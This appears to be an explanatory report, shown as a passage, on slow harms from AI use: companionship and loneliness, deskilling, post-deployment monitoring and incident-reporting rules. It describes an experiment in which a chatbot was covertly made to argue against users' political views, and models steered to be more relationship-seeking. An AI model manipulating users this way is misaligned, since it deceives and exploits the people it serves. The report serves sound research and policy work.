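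Comparison groups that work without AI can disappear quickly. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to repeat an experiment on how AI tools affect experienced programmers' speed. The experiment randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. In the new round, which began in August 2025, only a few months after the first experiment, more programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably contributed. It concluded that the new results did not reliably measure AI's effect on speed. The same problem would affect a study of lost skills.

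Randomly selecting users from a waiting list prevents some of this, because the people still waiting have not yet built their work around the system. But applicants who cannot get one developer's chatbot may use a rival's, in which case the study compares two groups of AI users. Keeping a group without any access would require developers to agree on a limit, or a school system or government to impose one. People would also have to accept waiting for years, which is easier to justify for a companion chatbot than for a medical tool.

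Comparison groups can reveal some harms that appear only when a whole community uses AI, if whole communities start at different times. A school system could introduce a chatbot in 20 schools and have 20 others wait, then compare grading, teaching and the results of pupils who never used it. Such studies provide less information than their size suggests, because pupils in the same school influence each other. If each school has 1,000 pupils and 5% of the variation in results lies between schools, 20,000 pupils provide as much information as about 390 unconnected ones. The comparison would still miss harms that arise only when a whole country adopts AI, such as employers no longer trusting any grades.

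The remaining benefit is time to finish studies of earlier models or to prepare schools and clinics. A developer might hope to shorten the wait by measuring early signs of harm, such as growing hours of use or less practice without AI. Cancer drugs show the risk of relying on indirect measures. Mooghali and colleagues note that many drugs approved on that basis still lack confirmed benefit, even after the FDA has converted their early approval to full approval. Early signs of harm can justify holding or reversing a release, but good early results are weaker evidence that the harm will not come.

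Long studies cost money and delay useful products. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) answers this objection by matching the evidence required to the role a product will play. A tool for an isolated task needs less follow-up than a permanent personal adviser, and providers should state how long their studies lasted. Under this approach, a developer could release a programming assistant to everyone while limiting a children's companion to 10,000 users for five years. Children whom the companion would have helped would go without it during that time, and many would be adults by the time the results arrived.

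## What studies of AI users have found about slow harms

The main studies of AI users have lasted between ten minutes and about a year. They show that help from AI can quickly change how well people work without it, and that attachment to a chatbot can grow over weeks. They do not yet show whether these changes last or keep growing.

Researchers often give the size of an effect in standard deviations, which measure how much people typically differ. An effect of 0.03 standard deviations moves an average person past about 1% of other people, and an effect of 0.36 moves them past about 14%.

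### A few weeks with a chatbot

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person one of three versions (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, impersonal or free choice). By the end, people were slightly less lonely on average but also socialised slightly less. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

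People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the trial lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less, even after Fang and colleagues adjusted for their starting scores. But the researchers did not randomly assign how long people used it, so someone going through a bad month might have talked to the chatbot more and also grown lonelier, without either causing the other.

The randomised features had small, mixed effects. Voice users were a little less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time, but these advantages faded with heavy use. People assigned personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent than people who could choose any topic. The average participant used ChatGPT for 5.3 minutes a day, so the results may not apply to people who talk to an AI companion for hours.

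In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games. Among the 155 people who finished, the two groups showed no overall difference in loneliness, social health or relationships. The chatbot group felt more desire for company after one and two weeks, but not after three. With about 78 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed a modest harm or benefit.

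Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika group who answered a follow-up survey had kept using the app, compared with 62% of the word-game group. This is some evidence that ordinary people do not quickly get hooked on companion chatbots. But the researchers assigned participants the app and paid them to use it, whereas most people who become attached to a companion chatbot sought one out.

Some short studies have found benefits. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) tested AI companions in single sessions and over seven days, with a control condition, and concluded that they relieve loneliness. Users could still become dependent later, since relief gives them a reason to come back.

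### Effects that need repeated use

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest sign that some effects need time to develop. In this trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions of an open-weight model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers had altered the model's internal workings so that the versions ranged from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. Another 1,506 people talked to a version once and answered questions a month later.

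At the first session, people rated the warmer versions of the chatbot 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But the sadness people reported when conversations ended rose by about 2 points a week, and faster with the warmer versions. People were enjoying the chatbot less but finding it harder to leave, which psychologists also see in addiction. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so it may partly reflect the end of the trial.

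A month with a warmer version also raised people's interest in future AI companionship by about 6 points compared with a month with a colder one. A single conversation had no detectable effect on this interest a month later. The odds that people chose to say goodbye to the chatbot at the end were twice as high after a month of use as after one session. A one-session test would have missed both results. The evidence is weaker than it could be because Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to one session or a month.

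None of this measurably changed people's well-being. Warmer versions of the AI had no detectable effect on emotional or social health compared with colder ones. People who spent the month discussing their feelings ended with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than people who discussed politics. That may be a missed benefit rather than a harm, since they ended with about the same emotional health as people who had only one session.

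### A year of companionship

The longest studies of companionship cover about a year, and none was randomised. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again after about 12 months. People who were heavily engaged at the start tended to stay that way, and people who stayed engaged had slightly lower well-being. Through this continued engagement, a user who was one standard deviation more engaged at the start scored 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations lower on well-being a year later. Zhang and colleagues found no significant direct link between initial engagement and later well-being.

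More engaged users also spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for most of their lower well-being. This could mean that chatbots displace friends, but the follow-up survey measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being all at once, so it cannot establish which came first. Unhappy people may withdraw from their friends and then turn to a chatbot. Half of the participants had used the service for more than a year before the study began, so their starting scores already included any harm from their first year.

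In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) tried to work out whether social use of chatbots comes before loneliness or after it. They surveyed about 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times over a year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. The results depended on how they measured loneliness. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots later became lonelier. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly reduce connection.

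Both could be true, with lonely people turning to chatbots and becoming lonelier. But the harm appeared on a single question and not on a fuller scale, so it is not yet well established. Folk and Dunn urge caution because the analysis was exploratory, meaning they were looking for patterns rather than testing a prediction fixed in advance.

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used old Reddit posts to compare 3,451 Replika users in the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika forum. The comparison groups were similar people who used other chatbots, voice assistants or no AI. In the year after their first forum post, Replika users wrote more in ways that suggest loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts, but they also wrote more about other people and expressed more grief.

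Unlike the surveys, this design has a record from before the first Replika post and a group that never posted about AI. Its weak point is using the first post as the starting date. Somebody may join a Replika forum months after installing the app. They may also join because of a bereavement or a breakup, which could itself explain the change in their writing.

### Skills after the help is gone

The evidence on skills covers much shorter periods. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave participants 12 fraction problems and let some of the participants use GPT-5 in a sidebar. They then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. Participants who had had access to the AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%.

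Liu and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in their first experiment. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group who were bad at fractions could pass by asking the AI. This rule and an attention check removed 26% of the group that worked alone and only 3% of the AI group, which left more people who were bad at fractions in the AI group.

A second experiment, with 585 people in the final analysis, fixed this by testing everyone before anyone used the AI. The gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71% of problems after losing the AI, against 77% for the other group. The AI group still skipped slightly more problems, but that difference could easily have been due to chance. The evidence that people solve fewer problems after losing the AI is therefore stronger than the evidence that they give up sooner.

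How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people who had worked alone. But participants chose how to use the AI, so less motivated people may have been more likely to ask for answers.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker effect in 124 people solving logic puzzles. For 20 minutes, some participants could buy hints from a simulated AI, at a low or a high price. In the final test without hints, all groups were equally accurate, and all had improved. People who had been offered low-priced hints took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 seconds for those who had been offered none. Participants who spent more time thinking for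 themselves improved more, while the number of hints they bought made little difference.

Both sets of experiments measured people immediately after they lost access to the AI, so they may have captured a brief loss of momentum, or missed practice that people could make up the next day, rather than a lasting loss of skill. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, skill did not erode on average, but people with cheap hints seemed to learn more slowly. Slower learning matters more for a pupil learning fractions than for an accountant who learned them 30 years ago. Liu and colleagues cite a trial in which high school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did worse on later unaided work, though the harm was smaller with a version that acted more like a tutor.

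### The colonoscopy study

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study of clinicians with direct evidence on whether experienced people lose skills they already have. That study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), concerned colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without the software in the three months before it was introduced with those they performed without it in the three months after.

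Before they began using the software, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when working without it, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). That is about six fewer patients in every 100 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the software may not have caused the fall.

Other researchers have challenged that interpretation, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) lists their objections. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the instrument, and doctors who hurried would find fewer adenomas without having lost any skill. The study included only 19 doctors, so a few could have driven the result. The average number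 of adenomas found per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths did not clearly fall.

Some of these objections are stronger than others. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for several factors and still found that the odds of detection were 31% lower after the software arrived. This partly answers the objection that the patients were different, although they could adjust only for what they had recorded. Advanced growths are rarer, so a real fall in detecting them would be hard to establish with 1,443 procedures. The adenoma count is a stronger objection, because doctors who had become less observant should have found fewer adenomas in total. An earlier randomised trial also found that this kind of software did not improve detection, which makes it less clear why doctors would come to depend on it.

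A Norwegian team has since taken up the question in a prospective trial, which collects new data instead of using old records. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* describes how the trial includes doctors with different levels of experience and counts how often they find a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Including beginners is useful because the software might slow a trainee's learning without reducing an expert's skill, or the reverse.

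Earlier technologies have been studied for longer, with mixed results. Margondai and colleagues cite research in which habitual users of satellite navigation had worse spatial memory and a steeper decline over three years. In aviation, automation has left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation and diagnose failures. However, two reviews, one of 79 classroom studies and one of 54, found that calculators improved students' skills, and a review covering more than 400,000 older adults linked the use of technology to less cognitive impairment. Generative AI might be worse than a calculator because it can take over the reasoning as well as the arithmetic, but Margondai and colleagues consider this a hypothesis with limited support so far.

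### A feared slow effect that proved small

Many people worry that a company could quietly instruct its chatbot to shift users' political views over time. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this on 3,160 American voters. They built a chatbot and gave participants four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one version argued against its users' views on universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Other participants used an unmodified version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

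Eight weeks of hints moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the hints would produce a shift of about 1 percentage point and the conversation about 21. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect of the hints was growing.

One reason was that, even after Velez and colleagues added features to encourage talk about economics, 40% of the people with the persuasive version never saw a mention of basic income. But more exposure did not seem to increase persuasion. The third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest openings, and were no more persuaded.

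Persuasion may also fade too quickly to build up. During the first four weeks of their study, Velez and colleagues had some people discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it. Opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and three weeks later 0.101 remained, so the effect shrank by roughly 16% a week. If people received the same amount of persuasion every week and it always faded at that rate, the total effect would level off at about six times one week's effect, and would reach three quarters of that level after eight weeks. An eight-week trial therefore gives a fair idea of what years of use would do when an effect fades like this.

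That reasoning does not apply to skills, because people do not automatically make up the practice they miss. The point about lack of opportunity does not apply either. A chatbot discusses the economy only when somebody brings it up, but its user misses a chance to practice writing every time it drafts a letter.

The experiment may overstate or understate how much a chatbot can shift people's views. Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which few people have firm views and paid participants to start at least ten conversations a week, which should have made persuasion easier. But they kept the hints subtle, and participants knew they might encounter persuasive material. A company could also slant its chatbot's answers on many topics at once, and for years. It would risk losing customers, though, since people with the persuasive version rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep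 using it.

### Why trials and long observation fail in opposite ways

The studies that can establish cause are short, and the long ones cannot establish cause.

| Study | Length | What researchers randomised | Who they compared users with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 10–15 minutes | Access to AI | People working alone |
| Wu and colleagues | 20 minutes of access | Access to hints and their price | People working alone |
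| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks, follow-up 4 weeks later | Chatbot or word games | Word-game players |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Version and topic, not time | Other ChatGPT users |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Version and topic, not number of sessions | Users of other versions |
| Velez and colleagues | 8 weeks | Hidden persuasion | Users of an unmodified chatbot |
| Budzyń and colleagues | 3 months before, 3 after | Nothing | Earlier patients |
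| Zhang and colleagues | About 12 months | Nothing | Less engaged users |
| Folk and Dunn | 12 months | Nothing | The same people at other times |
| Yuan and colleagues | 1 year before, 1 after | Nothing | Similar Reddit users |

Random assignment allows a fair comparison only while participants do what the researchers ask. Researchers can pay people to avoid chatbots for three weeks, but are unlikely to manage it for five years. Studies that observe people's own choices can run that long, but people who choose an AI companion may already have been lonelier than others, or becoming so, and following them for longer doesn't remove that difference.

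Longer trials also become more like observational studies, because more people drop out. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, 11% of participants did not complete the month. If people kept leaving at that rate, about a quarter would remain after a year, and those who stayed would no longer be a random selection.

Zhang and colleagues lost 63% of their participants, mostly because people had left the website that recruited them. Heavier users were less likely to return. Dropout can make a harm look rarer than it is. If 100 of 1,000 users became seriously lonely, and 20% of them answered the follow-up survey compared with 40% of the others, the researchers would find 20 lonely people among 380 respondents, or about 5% instead of the true 10%. Zhang and colleagues corrected statistically for dropout, but no correction can fully account for reasons that nobody measured.

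Because models change, a trial's results soon go out of date and a long study may cover several versions. Zhang and colleagues did not know what Character.AI had changed during their study. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking friendliness rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. Someone who used chatbots throughout those years was therefore probably exposed to more of it over time. The typical 2025 model was still somewhat less relationship-seeking than the version that produced the most attachment in their trial, so a further rise could make newer chatbots harder to leave than those in older studies.

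METR had trouble finding programmers willing to work without AI, and researchers studying other groups may come to have the same trouble. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German university three times in about six months. The share using AI daily rose from 52% to 96%. Only 21 to 36 people answered each time, and they were not always the same people, so the exact figures are unreliable. But a study that began there with users and non-users would have had almost no non-users left by the end.

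When non-users are hard to find, researchers can only compare heavier users with lighter ones, as Fang and colleagues did using time spent with the chatbot. A new trial of AI companionship would also have this problem, since a third of the participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial had already used AI for companionship or emotional support in the year before it began.

### How large the harms could be

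The average effects on well-being have been small so far. Kirk and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for the effect of warmer versions on emotional health runs from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, which makes a large average effect within a month unlikely. The yearly association in Zhang and colleagues' survey is about as small, and AI may not have caused it.

But a small average effect can hide serious harm to a few people. A fall of 0.03 standard deviations could mean that every user is slightly worse off, or that 3% of users fall by a full standard deviation and the rest don't change. Kirk and colleagues looked at individuals and found that 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate that for every 23 people who use a warmer version instead of a colder one, one more develops this pattern. When people also talk about their feelings, as they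 do with a companion, the figure is one in 11. The pattern is an early sign of dependence rather than an illness, but one in 11 of a hundred million users would be about nine million people.

The total harm also depends on whether effects add up over time. If each year of heavy use lowered well-being by 0.03 standard deviations, the loss after ten years would be 0.3, which is substantial. If people adapted after the first year, the loss would stay at 0.03. Persuasion seems closer to the second case. For loneliness and skills, nobody has followed users long enough to tell.

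The evidence partly supports the claim that slow harms exist. Trials have shown that attachment can grow over weeks and that people can perform worse on their own right after getting AI help, and the colonoscopy study suggests that experts may be affected within months. It is reasonable to worry that years of use cause serious and lasting harm to typical users, but there is no good evidence for or against this.

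Few AI researchers are looking for evidence of slow harms. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found ten on cognitive or mental-health harms, none of them on deskilling. Psychologists and doctors publish elsewhere, so the search understates the total amount of research. Chalkidis and Søgaard think companies have little commercial reason to study such harms, and that researchers prefer dangers they can identify in a single piece of text, such as a violent or racist answer. Dependence may become apparent only over hundreds of conversations that each look harmless.

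## How harms are watched for after release

Few researchers follow AI users for years, so a slow harm would probably have to show up in data that companies, employers and governments collect for other reasons. Someone would have to record the relevant measure for long enough, and someone would need a duty to respond when it changed.

### Who holds the data

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) sorts the useful information into three kinds. Integration data show which companies and sectors have built a model into their work and how heavily they use it. Application data record what people do with a product, such as what they ask a chatbot. Incident and impact data cover accidents, near misses and wider changes, for example in employment.

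| Kind of data | Who holds it | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Integration | Hosts, the companies that run models for customers | Business surveys, estimates of web traffic |
| Application use | Makers of applications, and often the host | Chats that users donate, summaries that companies choose to publish |
| Incidents and impacts | Hospitals, schools, employers, statistical offices, the people affected | News reports, public incident databases, official statistics |

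OpenAI develops and hosts the model behind ChatGPT and runs the application, so it holds the first two kinds of data for that product. For other products, the data are split between companies. Duolingo's language-learning application Duolingo Max uses GPT-4, so Duolingo has information about its learners while OpenAI processes their requests. If someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a private computer, no company collects any data.

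Outsiders see little of how AI is used after release or what effects it has. Stein and Dunlop write in *Safe beyond sale* (2024) that governments mostly do not know whether their own courts or utility companies use AI. In *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, Pratt and Tanjaya reviewed providers' practices for the non-profit Partnership on AI and found that providers collect some information on their models' effects but generally do not share it. Anthropic's published statistics on how people use Claude were an early exception.

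Stein and colleagues want governments to link the three kinds of data, because no one kind is enough to show that AI caused a change.

### One slow harm, followed through the data

Suppose 10,000 family doctors start using a general-purpose model to help with diagnosis. They used to recognise a certain serious disease at the first visit in 90% of cases, and with the model they recognise it in 93%. But they get less practice, and their success rate without the model falls to 89% in the first year, 88% in the second and 87% in the third. Each doctor sees ten patients with the disease a year and handles one case in 20 without the model, perhaps during an outage or on a home visit.

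| | Year before the model | Third year with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Cases handled with the model | 0 | 95,000 |
| Of these, missed | 0 | 6,650 |
| Cases handled without the model | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| Of these, missed | 10,000 | 650 |
| All missed cases | 10,000 | 7,300 |

Patients as a group are better off, because the model prevents far more missed cases than the loss of skill causes. The loss would become serious if the model became unavailable or began to make mistakes that doctors no longer noticed.

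The provider's usage logs might give the earliest hint of harm. Doctors who once entered their own diagnosis and asked the model to check it might, within months, ask it what the patient has. The logs would show this change of habit, but not how well the doctors would diagnose without the model. The provider also does not know which patients turned out to have the disease. The hospital does, but it may not know which doctors consulted a model, especially if some used personal accounts.

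Incident reports would almost certainly miss the decline. In the third year it causes 150 extra missed cases, spread over 10,000 doctors who have always missed some. Meanwhile, total missed cases have fallen by 2,700. Nobody would think to report the 150 as AI incidents, because the doctors were working without AI at the time. Incident reports suit sudden events with an obvious cause, such as a chatbot recommending a lethal dose of a medicine.

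A day-long outage would make the problem more visible. Doctors see about 400 patients with the disease each working day, and during the outage they would miss about 52 of them instead of the usual 29. But without the model, they would have missed about 40 even with their old skills. About half of the increase would therefore come from losing the model's help and half from lost skill, and no one could tell the two apart from a single report.

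Ordinary performance records would be misleading, since they would show doctors recognising 92.7% of cases, up from 90%. The decline would be visible only if the records also noted whether the doctor used the model in each case. With national records that included this, researchers would have about a 60% chance of detecting the decline from the first year's cases and a 99% chance from the second year's. A hospital group with 100 of these doctors would have only 50 unaided cases a year, and about a 10% chance of detecting the decline from the third year's cases.

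These chances apply only if the cases doctors handle without the model are a random sample. If doctors skip the model when a case looks easy, their results without it will make them seem more skilled than they are. A health service could avoid this by testing a sample of doctors every year, with the model switched off, on recorded cases of equal difficulty.

Surveys could show that most doctors rarely diagnose patients without the model, which would be a good reason to test their unaided performance. They may not reveal a loss of skill, because doctors who get good results with the model may not notice it. Surveys could also establish when each clinic adopted the model. If unaided performance fell first in the clinics that adopted it first, the model would be a more likely cause than, say, a change in medical training.

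### What NIST found missing

The example assumes that somebody measured the doctors' skill before the model arrived and kept measuring it afterwards. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* that this often doesn't happen. They held three workshops for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), with more than 250 participants, and reviewed 87 papers. Participants asked whether anyone had established baselines and how large a change should trigger a review. Some effects require long-term tracking, which requires more logging and delays results.

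Rao and colleagues list as a separate gap that incident logs fail to capture large-scale impacts. One paper they cite raises the question of how a reporting system could record a harm that is spread over thousands of people and may be unobservable in any one of them. The doctors' 150 missed cases are a harm of this kind. Participants also complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, and journalists are unlikely to cover a decline of one percentage point a year.

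Another gap concerns how people's behaviour changes as they use AI. Participants wanted to know how to document these changes and who the users are, since a product used by children carries different risks from one used by office staff. Asking users directly is difficult because many ignore pop-up surveys, and those who respond tend to be unhappy. One participant said that even simple studies of people could wait months for internal approval.

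Participants were also unsure what should happen once monitoring finds something. One asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Slow harms make this harder because there may never be a specific point when someone has to decide what to do.

The review collects concerns but does not measure how many companies share them. It also focuses on the AI system itself and, to keep the work manageable, leaves out societal indicators and broad economic trends, the data most likely to reveal harms that appear only when a whole society uses AI.

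*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) also limits its scope, covering each stage of risk management from planning to mitigation but not monitoring, review or reporting. Its findings on planning still matter for slow harms, because the plan determines which effects an organisation looks for. Most organisations do not systematically list even the ways people might misuse their systems, and harms from ordinary use are easier to overlook. A developer that never lists loss of skill as a possible effect has no reason to measure people's skills before release, and nobody can take that measurement afterwards.

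### What developers must report, and how soon

Legislators have begun to require incident reports, mostly with short deadlines.

| Rules | Status | What developers report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to comply with the AI Act | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| | | Death | 10 days |
| | | Serious harm to physical or mental health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
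| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, sooner if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |

The state laws barely cover slow harm. California's focuses on catastrophic risk, as the title of Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) indicates. New York's defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing certain crimes without human oversight, or escaping control. A rise in loneliness among a million people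 over five years would not count.

The reporting forms are also built around sudden events. California requires the date of the incident, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York will also let members of the public submit reports, but these too must include a date, according to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance. A gradual loss of skill has no specific date to report. Both states also require large developers to submit summaries of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries are due every three months in New York and, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, in California, but they do not cover how customers fare.

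The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and the Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The EU's Code of Practice sets the detailed deadlines (Future of Life Institute, *Safety & Security Chapter*). It counts serious harm to mental health as a serious incident, so a provider that learned its chatbot had made a user severely ill would have 15 days to report it.

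But that period starts only when the provider learns that its model was involved, or has good reason to suspect it. If a harm goes unnoticed for six years, the provider can still report it on time. The deadline therefore shortens only the last step of the detection lag. In the doctors' case, the code might cover a death that the model indirectly led to, but the provider would first have to connect the death with a model that nobody was using.

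The code's monitoring rules are more useful for slow harm than its incident rules. Providers agree to gather information on their models' effects for as long as they offer the models. Suggested methods include user feedback and support for independent research. The code lists public mental health among the areas where risks may arise. Providers must also update their risk reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions, such as when a more capable model will replace the current one within a month.

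Providers choose their own monitoring methods, and the code does not require them to follow a group of users for years. Monitoring also ends when the provider retires the model. Some recent models lasted only about 16 months, so a harm that took five years to appear would emerge long after the provider's duty to look for it had ended. But providers must keep documentation of serious incidents for five years, and some technical documentation for ten years after a model goes on the market.

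Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, must report incidents under a different article of the AI Act, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the starting date for this duty, but lawmakers have since postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

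Voluntary reporting has also been biased towards sudden or deliberate harm. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no published framework from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI for reporting serious incidents. Several of these companies did publish accounts of hackers and propagandists misusing their models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had also agreed to share information about security flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities, but the agreement did not cover gradual effects on users.

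### What medicine has that AI lacks

As well as relying on people to notice bad events, drug regulators can require a company to study patients after approval, as the FDA does for many cancer drugs. No general-purpose AI provider has a comparable duty to find out whether its users are worse off after five years. The MHRA, the British medicines regulator, says medical device makers also have a continuing legal duty to collect and analyse safety data, report problems to it and investigate the cause.

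Medicine also has shared reporting systems. In the United States, doctors and patients can report suspected side effects to the FDA through a programme called MedWatch, which brings together similar cases from different hospitals. AI has several incident databases, but Rao and colleagues cite a study finding that each uses its own criteria. A case that one database counts may be missing from another, which makes trends hard to identify.

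Linked health records are the most important tool for detecting slow harms. Researchers can look up the hospital records of everyone who received a certain drug years earlier and compare them with those of similar patients who did not take it. This can reveal a harm even if nobody suspected the drug when the patients fell ill. GHWP, an international body for medical-device regulation, says that this kind of active surveillance can find problems earlier than waiting for reports, and that it is relatively well established for drugs.

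AI has no equivalent of a prescription to link a person's use to later harm. A school knows its pupils' marks and an AI provider knows which accounts are used heavily, but usually nobody can connect the two. For monitoring, medical devices are a closer comparison than drugs. GHWP finds devices harder to monitor than drugs because they vary greatly, manufacturers keep changing them, results depend on the user's technique, and records often do not identify the exact device. All of these problems also apply to chatbots.

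Medicine's record also suggests that monitoring has limits, since harmful drugs have often stayed on sale for years after the first report of harm. Stein and colleagues describe monitoring in other industries as at least partly effective. In health care, incident reporting works best when a report leads to a standard corrective action. Investigations by transport safety boards have sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries. Better data on AI would therefore help only if some institution had the staff and the duty to follow up on it, as well as the power to act.

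### Privacy, cost and access

The main objection to opening up usage data is that chats can be extremely private. People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and political opinions. Stein and Dunlop warn that government scanning of these conversations would limit political freedom. Even with names removed, the times and details of someone's activity may still identify them.

Researchers can study how people use AI while seeing less of their private conversations. They can ask users to donate chats, though people who know they are sharing may not be typical. A company can publish totals instead of conversations, but coarser totals leave out more detail. Some systems let researchers run an analysis on a company's servers without seeing the underlying data. Pratt and Tanjaya suggest tools that let users consent to research, and legal protection for academics who study the data responsibly.

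Stein and Dunlop also mention limiting usage monitoring to businesses that run autonomous AI agents or work in high-risk fields. That would spare most private conversations but also leave out companion chatbots, where emotional dependence is most likely. They suggest that monitoring of consumer products could rely more on field tests of how these products affect people.

Researchers can study many slow harms, though, without reading any chats. In the doctors' case, they need to know when each clinic got the model and whether a doctor used it for a given patient. A study of loneliness could ask volunteers to report their weekly hours of use and fill in a yearly questionnaire. Linking this data to health or school records is still risky, because the linked file would be sensitive, but it is less risky than collecting millions of conversations.

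Cost is harder to overcome. Long studies need staff for years, and participants in NIST's workshops said some organisations avoid monitoring because it is expensive. If companies pay for studies of their own products, the work may be poor. Stein and colleagues cite research on industry-funded drug studies as a warning, and recommend public funding and independent researchers with proper access.

Companies also worry that figures on usage by sector or region would show competitors where to expand. A government could receive the figures in confidence, as Britain's Office for National Statistics does with payment data, and publish only totals. But Stein and colleagues note that full confidentiality has caused conflicts between commercial interests and public safety in other industries. It would also prevent the public from checking whether a regulator had ignored a warning.

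Voluntary sharing would be cheaper and quicker to set up, but the companies with the worst results would have the least reason to take part. But as Stein and colleagues point out, a company that must report misuse has an incentive to detect less of it. This applies even more to slow harms, which a company can avoid finding simply by not looking. A duty to carry out a particular study and publish the result, whatever it is, would be harder to evade than a duty to report any harm the company happens to find.

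## Whether a system can be withdrawn once people depend on it

If monitoring finds a harm, the provider of a hosted model can still switch the model off. How hard that is in practice depends on how much people would lose after building software, working habits or friendships around it.

### Five kinds of correction

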